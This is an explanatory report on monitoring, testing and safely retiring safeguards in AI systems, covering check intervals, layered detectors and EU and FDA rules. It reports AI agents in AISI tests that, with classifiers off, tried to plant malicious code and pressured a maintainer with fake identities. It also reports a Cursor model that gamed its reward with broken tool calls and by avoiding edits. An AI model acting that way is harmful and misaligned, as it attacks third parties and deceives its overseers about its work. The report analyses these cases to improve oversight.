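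The hospital doesn't seem to have published what replaced the alerts, if anything did. Nurses and doctors continued to examine patients, so they could still find sepsis in the ordinary way. No published study compares patients' outcomes with and without the alerts during those weeks, so the effect of the pause on patients is unknown. Later research used the model's scores for adult patients at the hospital through December 2020, which suggests that the model kept scoring patients while the alerts were off.

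### AI agents with their classifiers off

In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took harmful actions on the public internet. AISI is a government body that measures what leading AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. It had asked the agents to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models. For these runs, AISI turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are safeguards that block dangerous activity, to measure the models' full abilities. It also gave the agents open internet access.

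AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
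| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI describes no matching runs with the classifiers on, so these figures do not show what switching them off did. The comparison between models is also uncertain, because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from a single sustained effort.

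Several other conditions could have contributed. Some agents had misconfigured instructions that led them to believe they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to keep their internet use within bounds. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* says AISI's full technical report lists the disabled safeguards as one of five possible contributing factors. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, thinks the attacks were entirely unsurprising given the combination of open internet access and disabled classifiers. That view is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two.

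A fair experiment would run each challenge four ways, with the classifiers on or off and the agent connected to either the real internet or a convincing imitation. For safety, the runs on the imitation would have to come first. The results would still need careful interpretation, because a hacking challenge looks like an attack and the classifiers might stop the agent during the permitted part of the task. The agent would then take fewer harmful actions simply because it did less overall.

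With fewer resources, AISI could run saved transcripts through the classifiers and count how many of the 19 actions they would have blocked. This would not show what an agent would have tried next after a block.

AISI also had no system built to monitor the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring raised an alarm about unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Live monitoring might have detected the behaviour much earlier, although this too is an estimate, with no comparison to support it.

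### What on/off tests of language models can measure

Developers have run some matched tests of language-model safeguards. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers that screen what goes into and comes out of a Claude model, using 10,000 synthetic attempts to obtain dangerous information. The success rate was 86% with the classifiers off and 4.4% with them on. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

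This is much better evidence than any of the four cases, since the model and the attempts stayed the same. Its main weakness is that Anthropic wrote the test of its own product. Real attackers also change their approach when something blocks them, so a fixed set of attempts may overstate the protection. The result applies only to that model and those classifiers. A newer model might refuse more of the attempts itself, leaving fewer for the classifiers to block.

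The contractors whose conversations went unfiltered during the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters were doing assigned work, so their requests probably differed from the public's. Finding little misuse among them therefore provides almost no evidence of what would happen if the company turned the filters off for everyone.

A developer with several safeguards needs to test them separately as well as together. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as a combination of trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and detection after the event. Turning all of these off would measure their joint effect. To measure what the classifiers add, the developer has to turn off only the classifiers. Even a good classifier can add almost nothing if the model already refuses the same requests.

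### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of dangerous requests get past both, and removing either detector raises that share to 10%. If both detectors miss exactly the same requests, 10% get through whether one or both are running.

Most pairs of detectors are somewhere in between. The share that gets past both is

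P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

Call the last term *q*, the share of A's misses that B also misses. Removing B multiplies the number of misses by 1/*q*.

| *q* | Missed per 1,000 with both | Missed with A alone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| 40% | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times |
| 100% (same misses) | 100 | 100 | None |

The table shows why a detector's own accuracy is a poor guide to whether an operator can remove it. B misses 10% of requests in every row. In Anthropic's test, if the classifiers let through only attempts that would also have succeeded without them, *q* was 4.4 / 86, or about 5%. Removing them would therefore have let about 20 times as many attempts succeed.

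Estimating *q* takes many test cases, because only A's misses count. If an operator plants 200 dangerous requests and A misses 20, the operator can use only those 20 to estimate *q*. If B misses eight of them, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 61%. Removing B could then multiply the number of missed requests by 1.6 to 4.6. An operator who knows what A tends to miss can narrow this range by planting more requests of that kind.

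It is usually too optimistic to assume that monitors fail independently. Two classifiers trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same problems, and two monitors that read the same log will both fail if the log does. Human supervisors are not independent of the machine either. According to research the NTSB reviews, people who supervise an automated system are worse at detecting its failures when it rarely fails. Uber's system relied on its operator in the emergencies it couldn't handle, but she had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode, and many uneventful trips had given her reason to stop watching.

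Extra detectors can also add false alarms. If each of two detectors wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, together they flag up to 2%. Removing one could halve the false alarms, which helps if reviewers have more alerts than they can read. An operator should therefore compare how many dangerous requests reviewers stop with and without the detector.

A lack of reported harm after an operator removes a monitor is weak evidence that the removal was safe. Suppose a chatbot receives ten dangerous requests a day and has two independent detectors that each miss 10% of them. If the operator removes one detector, the expected number of dangerous requests that go undetected rises from three a month to 30. If one in 100 of these leads to harm that somebody reports, the operator should expect 0.3 reports a month. The chance of a month with no reports is then e^(−0.3), or 74%, compared with 97% before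 the removal. Most operators in this position would therefore see no reports in the first month and might conclude that the detector they removed had been useless.

### What the operator no longer knows

Turning off a monitor also removes the information needed to judge that decision. If the retailer stops reviewing its 100 sampled conversations a day in June, it can't say in September whether the chatbot has got worse since June. Restarting the reviews gives a figure for September, but there will be none for the months in between unless someone kept the conversations. Storing conversations is often cheap compared with reviewing them, so an operator who wants to save money can stop the reviews and still store a random sample.

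Retiring an evaluation causes a similar problem. Developers have good reason to replace a test when its questions have leaked into training data or every new model scores close to 100%. But the new test has its own level of difficulty, so its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Suppose version 1 of a model scores 86% on the old test, and version 2, introduced at the same time as a new test, scores 71% on the new one. The 15-point fall could come from a harder test, a worse model or both.

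Running version 1 on the new test would show how the two versions compare. If it scores 66%, version 2 is five points better on that test. The developer still can't reliably convert old scores into new ones by subtracting 20 points, because the gap between the tests may differ for stronger and weaker models. Running both tests on several versions is safer, but it is possible only while the old versions are available.

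A test that every recent version of a model passes can no longer show improvement, but it can still show a decline. If a model has passed all 200 old cases for a year and then fails ten, something has probably changed. OpenAI reran attacks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra to check that they no longer worked.

Readers of published results need to know when a test or its scoring changes. The revision log for Astra's system card, in which OpenAI (2026) reports its safety tests, gives two examples. One entry, from 22 September 2026, records corrected scores on a set of medical evaluations. Another records that, to reduce confusion, OpenAI rewrote the section on metagaming (when a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it) and removed a chart comparing metrics. Without the log, someone comparing an early copy of the document with a later one could mistake the corrected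 scores for a change in the model. Removing a confusing chart is reasonable, but archiving the old figures would let outsiders make their own comparisons.

### How to retire a monitor safely

Suppose the retailer has an old keyword filter that flags abusive messages and wants to replace it with one based on a language model. The cases above suggest five things to settle before it turns the old filter off, although nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole.

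1. **The reason.** The retailer should write down a specific reason that someone can check later, such as "reviewers spend two hours a day on its false alarms". Uber's reason for turning off Volvo's brakes was specific enough for engineers to remove it. "The filter is noisy" gives them much less to work with.

2. **The marginal value.** This is the number of cases that only the old filter catches. Say that reviewers confirmed 300 abusive messages over six months, of which the new filter caught 294 and only the old filter caught the other six. Retiring the old filter would lose 2% of the known cases. Someone should read those six messages, because six threats of violence would matter more than six mild insults. Even if there had been none, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, since a 1% share would produce no examples among 300 cases about one time in 20. Messages that both filters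 missed don't appear in this count at all.

3. **The overlap.** Both filters should run on the same messages for a while, with the new one acting on what it finds and the old one only recording. The length of the overlap should depend on the number of abusive messages and not just on the calendar. At 50 a month, two weeks would provide only about 25 cases, so the retailer might add planted ones. It should also check everything the old filter did, including tasks that nobody assigned to it. Uber's tablet replaced the second employee's note-taking but not their attention to the road, and engineers at Anthropic removed a workaround without knowing that it was hiding another fault.

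4. **The owner.** One named person should be responsible for the decision and have the authority to turn the old filter back on. At Uber, the head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

5. **The review date.** A good decision can go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. Until the review, the retailer should keep the old filter's code, thresholds and latest test results so that it can restore the filter and compare it with the new one.

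The fifth point also applies to temporary exemptions, such as turning off a filter for a test. These can be riskier than a planned retirement because everyone expects someone else to end them. If an exemption expires automatically after a week, somebody has to decide whether it is still needed.

An emergency may leave no time for an overlap. A hospital whose nurses can't keep up with false alarms needs relief the same day. It can stop showing the alerts, or show only those with the highest scores, while the model keeps scoring every patient and storing the results. The pause could end after two weeks unless a named doctor renews it. The hospital could then use the stored scores to check how many of the patients the model would have flagged had sepsis that the staff found late.

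## How often should a changing system be checked?

There is no standard answer. Participants at the NIST workshops asked how often to check, whether checks should follow a schedule or respond to events, and whether "continuous" monitoring means literally continuous. Rao and colleagues list these as open questions, along with what should trigger a re-evaluation and when an operator can stop. Simple arithmetic helps considerably in answering them, but it requires numbers that many operators have probably never estimated.

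### Where the time goes

The time between the start of a decline and its repair has three parts: waiting for the next check, gathering enough evidence, and acting on it. Checking more often shortens only the first. Suppose the retailer runs its evaluation every Monday, takes two days to grade the answers and needs a week to agree on a fix. If a fault begins at a random moment, the next Monday is 3.5 days away on average, so the fault lasts an average of 12.5 days. Daily checks would reduce this to 9.5 days. Keeping the Monday checks but agreeing on a fix in two days would reduce it to 7.5 days.

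*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026), a preliminary working paper, describes a recruitment firm, micro1, that seems to have taken longer to act on findings than to get them. The firm uses an AI agent to conduct job interviews by voice and video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in batches about a fortnight apart, and half the scores in a batch arrived within about a week. But the firm changed the live agent's behaviour only three times in those five months. Weekly batches would have produced findings sooner, but not necessarily repairs. The firm may have chosen to bundle its changes into a few releases, which would look the same in the records. In the paper's model, checking has no value at any interval if the repair can't depend on what the check finds.

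### A rule for the interval

Suppose each check costs *c*, harmful changes arrive at a rate of *r* per day, and each one costs *h* per day until a check finds it. If the operator checks every *T* days, the checks cost *c*/*T* per day. A harmful change is on average *T*/2 days old at the next check, so the harm averages *rhT*/2 per day:

daily cost = c/T + rhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, equals zero, which gives

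T = √( 2c / (rh) )

If a check costs $2,000, a harmful change occurs every 60 days, and each change costs $5,000 a day until it is found, the best interval between checks is √48 days, or about 7 days. The table gives daily costs to the nearest dollar.

| Interval | Checks | Harm before a check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $2,000 | $42 | $2,042 |
| 3.5 days | $571 | $146 | $717 |
| 7 days | $286 | $292 | $577 |
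| 14 days | $143 | $583 | $726 |
| 30 days | $67 | $1,250 | $1,317 |

Checking twice or half as often as necessary costs only about 25% more than the best schedule. Few operators know *r* or *h* precisely, but because the formula takes a square root, errors in these estimates have a smaller effect on the interval. For example, an estimate of *r* that is four times too high only halves the interval. Each day taken to gather evidence and act adds $83 a day to the cost, but doesn't change the best interval.

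One question in the NIST report is whether re-evaluation should end once more powerful models are in use. An old system can still harm the people who depend on it, so the checks should continue, but less often. Under the rule, if three-quarters of its users leave and *h* falls in proportion, the best interval between checks doubles.

Zhang and Esposito trace this reasoning to Duncan's 1956 work on the economics of control charts. Their version replaces sudden faults with reliability that drifts at random. They didn't know what a batch of reviews or a failed interview cost micro1, so they estimated how quickly a past evaluation goes out of date. Between known updates, the agent's score moved by about 0.086 standard deviations in a typical week. Random movements partly cancel, so over five weeks they add up to 0.086 × √5, or 0.19. Together with the uncertainty left over from the last batch,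 this matches 0.20, the largest change they saw around an update. After about five weeks without a check, the firm could no longer have told whether a change of that size had happened.

The five-week estimate has a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks. A single unexplained jump in late May accounts for most of the change, and without it the batches are consistent with no drift. Other operators would do better to apply the method to their own systems than to adopt the five-week figure.

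### When the assumptions fail

The rule applies when every check finds every fault. If each check has an independent chance *p* of finding a fault, the average wait grows from *T*/2 to *T*(1/*p* − 1/2). With *p* at 50%, the best interval in the example shrinks to four days and the daily cost rises to $1,000. A check that costs twice as much but finds every fault would run about every ten days and bring the daily cost to $816, so improving a weak check can save more than repeating it.

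In practice, a test that misses a fault once tends to miss it again. On a channel where micro1 tried out changes before release, reviewers' overall impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 to 3.9, while their scores on a detailed checklist barely moved. Running the checklist every day would not have revealed the problem. More frequent short tests would also have missed the Claude Code caching fault.

The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily. A leaked address or a car crash does its damage at once, so the operator needs a safeguard rather than more frequent checks. Other harms grow faster the longer a fault lasts. A customer might forgive one wrong answer but leave after a month of them, which is a reason to check more often.

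Complaints can limit the harm too. If customers reported every fault within three days, running no checks would cost at most $250 a day, less than half the cost of the best schedule. A paid evaluation is therefore most useful for faults that customers don't recognise, such as a wrong returns deadline.

Finally, the rule assumes that faults are equally likely on any day. They probably cluster around updates, which is the main argument for letting events trigger some checks.

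### Calendar, triggered and continuous checks

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) lists events that should reopen an evaluation: a model update, a change to the index of documents the system searches, a revised prompt, a new type of request, a changed review procedure, or a shift in the failures people observe. Operators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the system rather than start from scratch each time. How much they retest should depend on the stakes, how much they know about the change, and how broad a claim they want to make.

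*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, describes a quick first check after an update. The operator runs the old and new versions on the same requests and counts how often the type of outcome differs, such as when one version answers and the other refuses. This can reveal changes that cancel out in the average. If 3% of all requests change from answered to refused and another 3% change from refused to answered, the refusal rate stays the same but 6% of outcomes have changed. The count misses answers that change from right to wrong, so the operator has to score correctness separately. It also includes chance variation, which the operator can measure by running the old version twice on the same requests.

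Triggers work only for changes that somebody knows about. Vendors can change a hosted model silently, so *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) recommends revalidating such systems regularly. The micro1 data supports this advice, because most of the movement in the agent's overall score happened between batches with no logged update to the live agent. The cause could have been a setting outside the code repository, a silent update by the vendor, or a change in who was applying for jobs.

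Checks run on a fixed schedule can catch such changes. *GardenBench* (2026) presents a small, cheap evaluation that researchers can run on hosted models every day. In a nine-day trial in late July, GPT-5.6 Sol's performance fell slightly from the 26th to the 27th, and on the 29th OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing suggests that the change may have caused the drop, but a drop this small in such a short trial could easily be chance.

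Checks run on a fixed schedule often miss short faults. A perfect check every *T* days catches a fault that lasts *L* days with probability *L*/*T*, if *L* is shorter than *T*. Claude Code's brevity instruction lasted about four days, so a weekly check would have had a 57% chance of running while it was active, and a monthly check 13%. If the checks miss a fault, the operator never learns what went wrong, and the fault may come back.

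Continuous monitoring removes the wait for the next check, but gathering evidence still takes time. The earlier CUSUM example needed about five days to detect a three-point rise in failures, even though it used every scored output as it arrived. In the formula, the best interval is zero only if a check costs nothing. Continuous monitoring therefore suits signals that cost almost nothing to record, such as refusal rates and response times, but not answers that a person has to grade.

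The weaknesses of each method are a good reason to combine them. Suppose that half of the retailer's harmful changes come with updates it knows about, and that it knows of one update a month. Three schedules compare as follows:

- Checking only every seven days costs $577 a day, as before.
- Checking only after known updates costs $67 a day for the checks. If the other faults last 30 days until customers complain, they add $1,250 a day.
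- Checking after known updates and also every ten days costs about $475 a day in total.

Combining scheduled checks with a full check after every known update is not worthwhile if updates arrive more often than about every 12 days, because each full check after an update would then cost more than it saves. A retailer that edits its prompt twice a week could run a small test after each edit and run the full evaluation only after larger changes and on scheduled dates.

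An operator that can afford to run only part of its test set, and is mainly worried about decline, should start with the cases that the old version passed. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that uses several models for programming tasks and ranks them by their past results. It proposes testing the models fully once a year and, between full tests, running each new version only on the problems that the old version failed. This is a sensible way to save money when the aim is to find the best model, but it can't reveal degradation. A new version that fails problems the old one solved would keep its good record until the next annual test.

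### When to retrain

A model whose performance has declined may still not be worth retraining, since retraining costs money and the new version may have faults of its own. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) measures this trade-off by adding up the model's error rate over all periods, plus a penalty α for each retraining. The method uses the accuracy of earlier models to forecast how the current model and a retrained one would perform, and retrains when that looks likely to lower the total, after allowing for uncertainty.

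The table shows their results on data about electricity prices, where perfect foresight means the best schedule anyone could have chosen in hindsight.

| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |
| Forecasting | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |

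The drift alarm triggered one retraining on average, regardless of cost, because it responds only to changes in the data. That was too many when retraining was expensive and too few when it was cheap.

The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets and was a close second on the flight-delay data. However, in the main experiments it could draw on seven earlier periods, with a trained model for each, and a new service has no such history. The method also needs the correct answers to arrive soon enough to measure accuracy in each period.

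### Systems that learn from their users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains some of its models several times a day on how people use them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified account of the training, in which an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, on average. Training therefore pushes the model to show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

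Each update can be calculated only from data produced by the version Cursor is currently training, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

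In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. Cursor first checks it for significant regressions on several sets of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

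The account also describes two faults that came from the training itself:

- Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty for failing. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the code that Composer wrote. The model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions instead, because there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

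Jackson and colleagues don't report how long either fault lasted or whether pre-release tests showed any sign of it. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation, so each attempt to exploit the reward effectively becomes a bug report. This is reasonable for faults that users notice and dislike, but in the GPT-4o episode, users' ratings probably reinforced the fault. Composer also gets its feedback within about an hour, so code that looks fine at first but fails a month later would probably count as a success.

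Frequent updates also create a problem for slow tests. Suppose a new version is released every five hours and a thorough evaluation takes 24 hours. If the evaluation starts when a version is released, four newer versions will be out by the time the result arrives, and a fifth will be due an hour later. Testing every version would require running about five evaluations at the same time. With capacity for only one, the backlog would grow by almost four versions a day.

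The operator could instead put every version through a short test before release and give the 24-hour test to one version a day. Training continues from one version to the next, so a lasting fault will still be present at the next long test. The operator should keep a copy of every version so it can return to the last one that passed the long test and work out which update caused the fault. It also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for pausing updates when a version fails the long test, or several more versions with the same fault could go out while people discuss the result. The monitors also need retesting, because updates that change a model's weights can make an activation probe stale.

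### Small losses that add up

Suppose an operator compares each update with the version before it and rejects any that loses more than one percentage point. Twenty updates in a row could each lose half a point and pass, leaving the system ten points worse. This would take 20 months at one update a month, but only about four days at one every five hours.

Measuring each update carefully enough to catch a small decline requires many scored outputs. By the earlier formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 79.5% takes about 101,000 per version. Detecting the accumulated fall from 80% to 70% takes only about 290 per version, if the operator compares the latest version with the original.

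Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug development. They consider policies that approve an update if it is not much worse on any measure and better on at least one. Requiring an improvement sounds like protection, but it isn't enough. Suppose a diagnostic model detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy patients, and the policy allows a loss of up to one point:

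1. The first update loses one point on detection and gains 0.1 on clearing healthy patients, so it passes.
2. The second gains 0.1 on detection and loses one point on clearing healthy patients, so it passes too.
3. The model is now 0.9 points worse on both measures. After ten such pairs it would be nine points worse on both.

The second update would fail a comparison with the original model, because it is no better on either measure. But if an operator compares only with the original, a system that has improved by eight points since its release could lose all eight and still pass. An operator should therefore compare each update with both the previous version and the original, perhaps allowing a loss of one point from the previous version and two from the original. The series of half-point losses would then exceed the second limit at the fifth update, ignoring measurement error.

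Wrong approvals, like false alarms, can accumulate when tests are repeated. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, the chance that at least one gets through reaches 64% after 20 bad updates. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) proposes a remedy that doesn't require choosing the number of tests in advance.

One method divides a fixed total risk among all future updates. Update *r* gets a share of 6/(π²*r*²), which is 61% for the first, 15% for the second and 0.6% for the tenth. These shares never add up to more than 100%, however many updates follow. Later updates face a stricter test, but the number of test cases required grows only with the logarithm of *r*.

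Sun and colleagues tried this on two agents that analyse data. One decides whether two drug products are equivalent, and the other whether to launch a product feature. Their false-positive rates were supposed to stay at or below 5%, but reached 9.8% and 18.3% when a language model kept proposing updates and nobody checked them. With the checks, the rates stayed at or below 4.5%. The method relies on simulated data for which the right decision is known, and its guarantee covers only the simulated situations. Some situations, such as the behaviour of a retailer's customers, would be much harder to simulate.

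### When to renew the reference

A fixed reference can be an old version of the system or a stored set of test cases, and both eventually stop being useful. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks the designers of an evaluation to state in advance what would make them reconsider it. Its examples are shifts in performance, scores too high to leave room for improvement, test questions that have leaked into training data, and changes to the model or system. The retailer would add changes in its own policies and in the kinds of questions customers ask. It also needs a new reference version if the vendor withdraws the old one.

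A test set becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks it. Developers who keep the updates that score well on 200 stored questions will gradually fit the system to those questions. Sun and colleagues give an extreme example of a version that matches a reliable method on every stored case and is wrong on all others. They propose keeping the reference method fixed but running it and the new version on fresh data each time. The retailer could similarly run the old and new chatbots on last week's questions while the old one is available, and judge both against current policy.

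The people or models that score the outputs are also part of the reference. At micro1, a second reviewer joined in May and scored interviews 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer did on the same batches. As a result, the raw average hardly changed over the following months, even though the agent was improving. The researchers could correct for this only because both reviewers had scored interviews from those batches.

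The same kind of overlap can link an old test set to its replacement, but each conversion between their scores adds error. If each conversion is accurate to within one point, a chain of ten independent conversions is accurate only to within about three. The operator should therefore replace the reference only for a specific reason. If it were replaced with the latest version at every update, each version would be compared only with the one before it, and small losses could again add up unnoticed.

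## Do laws and company policies keep pace with updates?

Laws and company policies only partly keep pace with updates. The main laws call for a new check when a company makes a large, deliberate change, and some also call for one every year or every few years. Smaller changes, such as a new line in a prompt or a move to different chips, mostly don't trigger a new check, even though they caused several of the declines described earlier. A duty to monitor continuously would cover them, but the EU's version, the broadest so far, has no practical effect until December 2027.

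### The EU's monitoring duty

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The retailer's support chatbot would probably not count. The main rule for high-risk systems is Article 72 (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026). It requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must also write a monitoring plan, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risk.

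The AI Act lets providers choose how often to test a system after development. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 17 requires them to document how they will test the system and how often. Article 15 also requires them to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, which gives customers a baseline. A provider that retrains a model every month could plan to test it once a year, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that yearly testing was too infrequent for the risk.

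The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, must also monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. The provider and the deployer must each keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. Six months of logs is too little for the year-on-year comparison needed to tell a seasonal dip from a lasting decline.

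Regulators can ask for the plan and the logs, but Article 72 gives the public no right to see the results. The Act's list of finable breaches leaves out Article 72 but includes Article 16, which requires a quality management system, and Article 17 makes monitoring part of that system. On this reading, a provider that stops monitoring could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small companies).

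The Act doesn't specifically require a provider to announce that it has switched a monitor off. Article 20 comes closest. It requires a provider that finds its system in breach of the Act to fix it and, where applicable, inform the deployers. This would probably cover a failure of the automatic logging that the Act requires systems to have. It is less clear that it covers a provider whose staff stop reading the logs, since the system itself would not have changed.

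### When an update makes a new system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. It needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Recital 128, an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, describes this as a change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, or a change in its purpose.

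As an exception, changes that a system makes by learning after release don't count as substantial if the provider described and assessed them at the start. Suppose a company declares that its sepsis model will adapt to each hospital's patients, and that it will block any adaptation that takes the calibration slope outside 0.9 to 1.1. The model could then change every night without a new assessment. The recital describes such learning as automatic, so it is less clear whether the exception also covers models that engineers retrain by hand every quarter.

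CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through several borderline cases. CERRE is a European think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported the project or contributed to it. One case is a retailer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants. Extending the system to promotions, with new data and a feature that analyses videos, is likely to be a substantial modification. These changes are less clear:

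- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different groups.
- The retailer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

Whether the new language model needs another assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated the change. A provider therefore has a reason to describe its future updates broadly, to avoid later assessments. How well the rule works will depend on how specific regulators expect these descriptions to be. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

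CERRE's hospital example shows how an exempt update can damage a different system. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System C monitors patients afterwards and uses A's score to set how readily it raises an alert. The maker of A recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and A becomes more accurate. Suppose C uses a sensitive alert threshold for anyone with a risk above 10%, and A now gives a patient 8% instead of 12%. C will then alert the ward later, although nobody has changed C or tested it with the new scores. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but the maker of C can do this only if somebody tells it that A has changed.

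For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider, rather than an independent body, carries out any new assessment. Where an outside body issues a certificate, the certificate is valid for up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products. These are the longest calendar intervals in any of the regimes described here.

### Later dates, and an exemption for frozen models

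An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, so some providers may have only three months to apply them.

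If a high-risk system is on the market before the relevant date, the Act's rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore release a hiring model in November 2027, never redesign it, and never have to monitor it under Article 72, even though there is evidence that frozen models can lose calibration. The rule also gives companies a reason to put off redesigns that would improve older systems. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may still require some monitoring.

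### The code for general-purpose models

The largest language models fall under a different part of the Act. General-purpose models have no stated purpose and no first conformity assessment, so, as CERRE points out, there is no assessed baseline to compare an update with. Instead, providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with large-scale attacks. The European Commission says most relevant providers have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this.

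The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, requires updates both on a schedule and in response to events. A developer must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. It must update the report if something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, and if that something is a deliberate change by the developer, it must update the report before making the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It must review its whole safety framework at least once a year. Between full assessments, it must run lighter tests at points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

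One exception to the six-month update covers models whose capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed. This is a reasonable way to save paperwork, but the risk from an unchanged model can still grow as users learn new ways to misuse it. In that case only the event trigger applies, and it works only if the developer monitors the model, which the code commits signatories to do after release.

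The reports go mainly to the AI Office, and the public gets summaries where necessary. Although the code is voluntary, the underlying duties are mandatory. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Change control plans for American medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change. That suits a hip implant better than a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress gave a legal basis to the predetermined change control plan, which lets the FDA approve a set of future changes along with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 explains what such a plan should contain. For software that looks for signs of a stroke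 on brain scans, it might work like this:

1. The company lists the changes it intends to make. For example, it will retrain the model on images from two more makes of scanner. The device's intended use has to stay the same.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and the scores that a new version must reach. The protocol also says how the update will reach hospitals.
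3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the company later retrains the model, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application, and it keeps a record of the tests.
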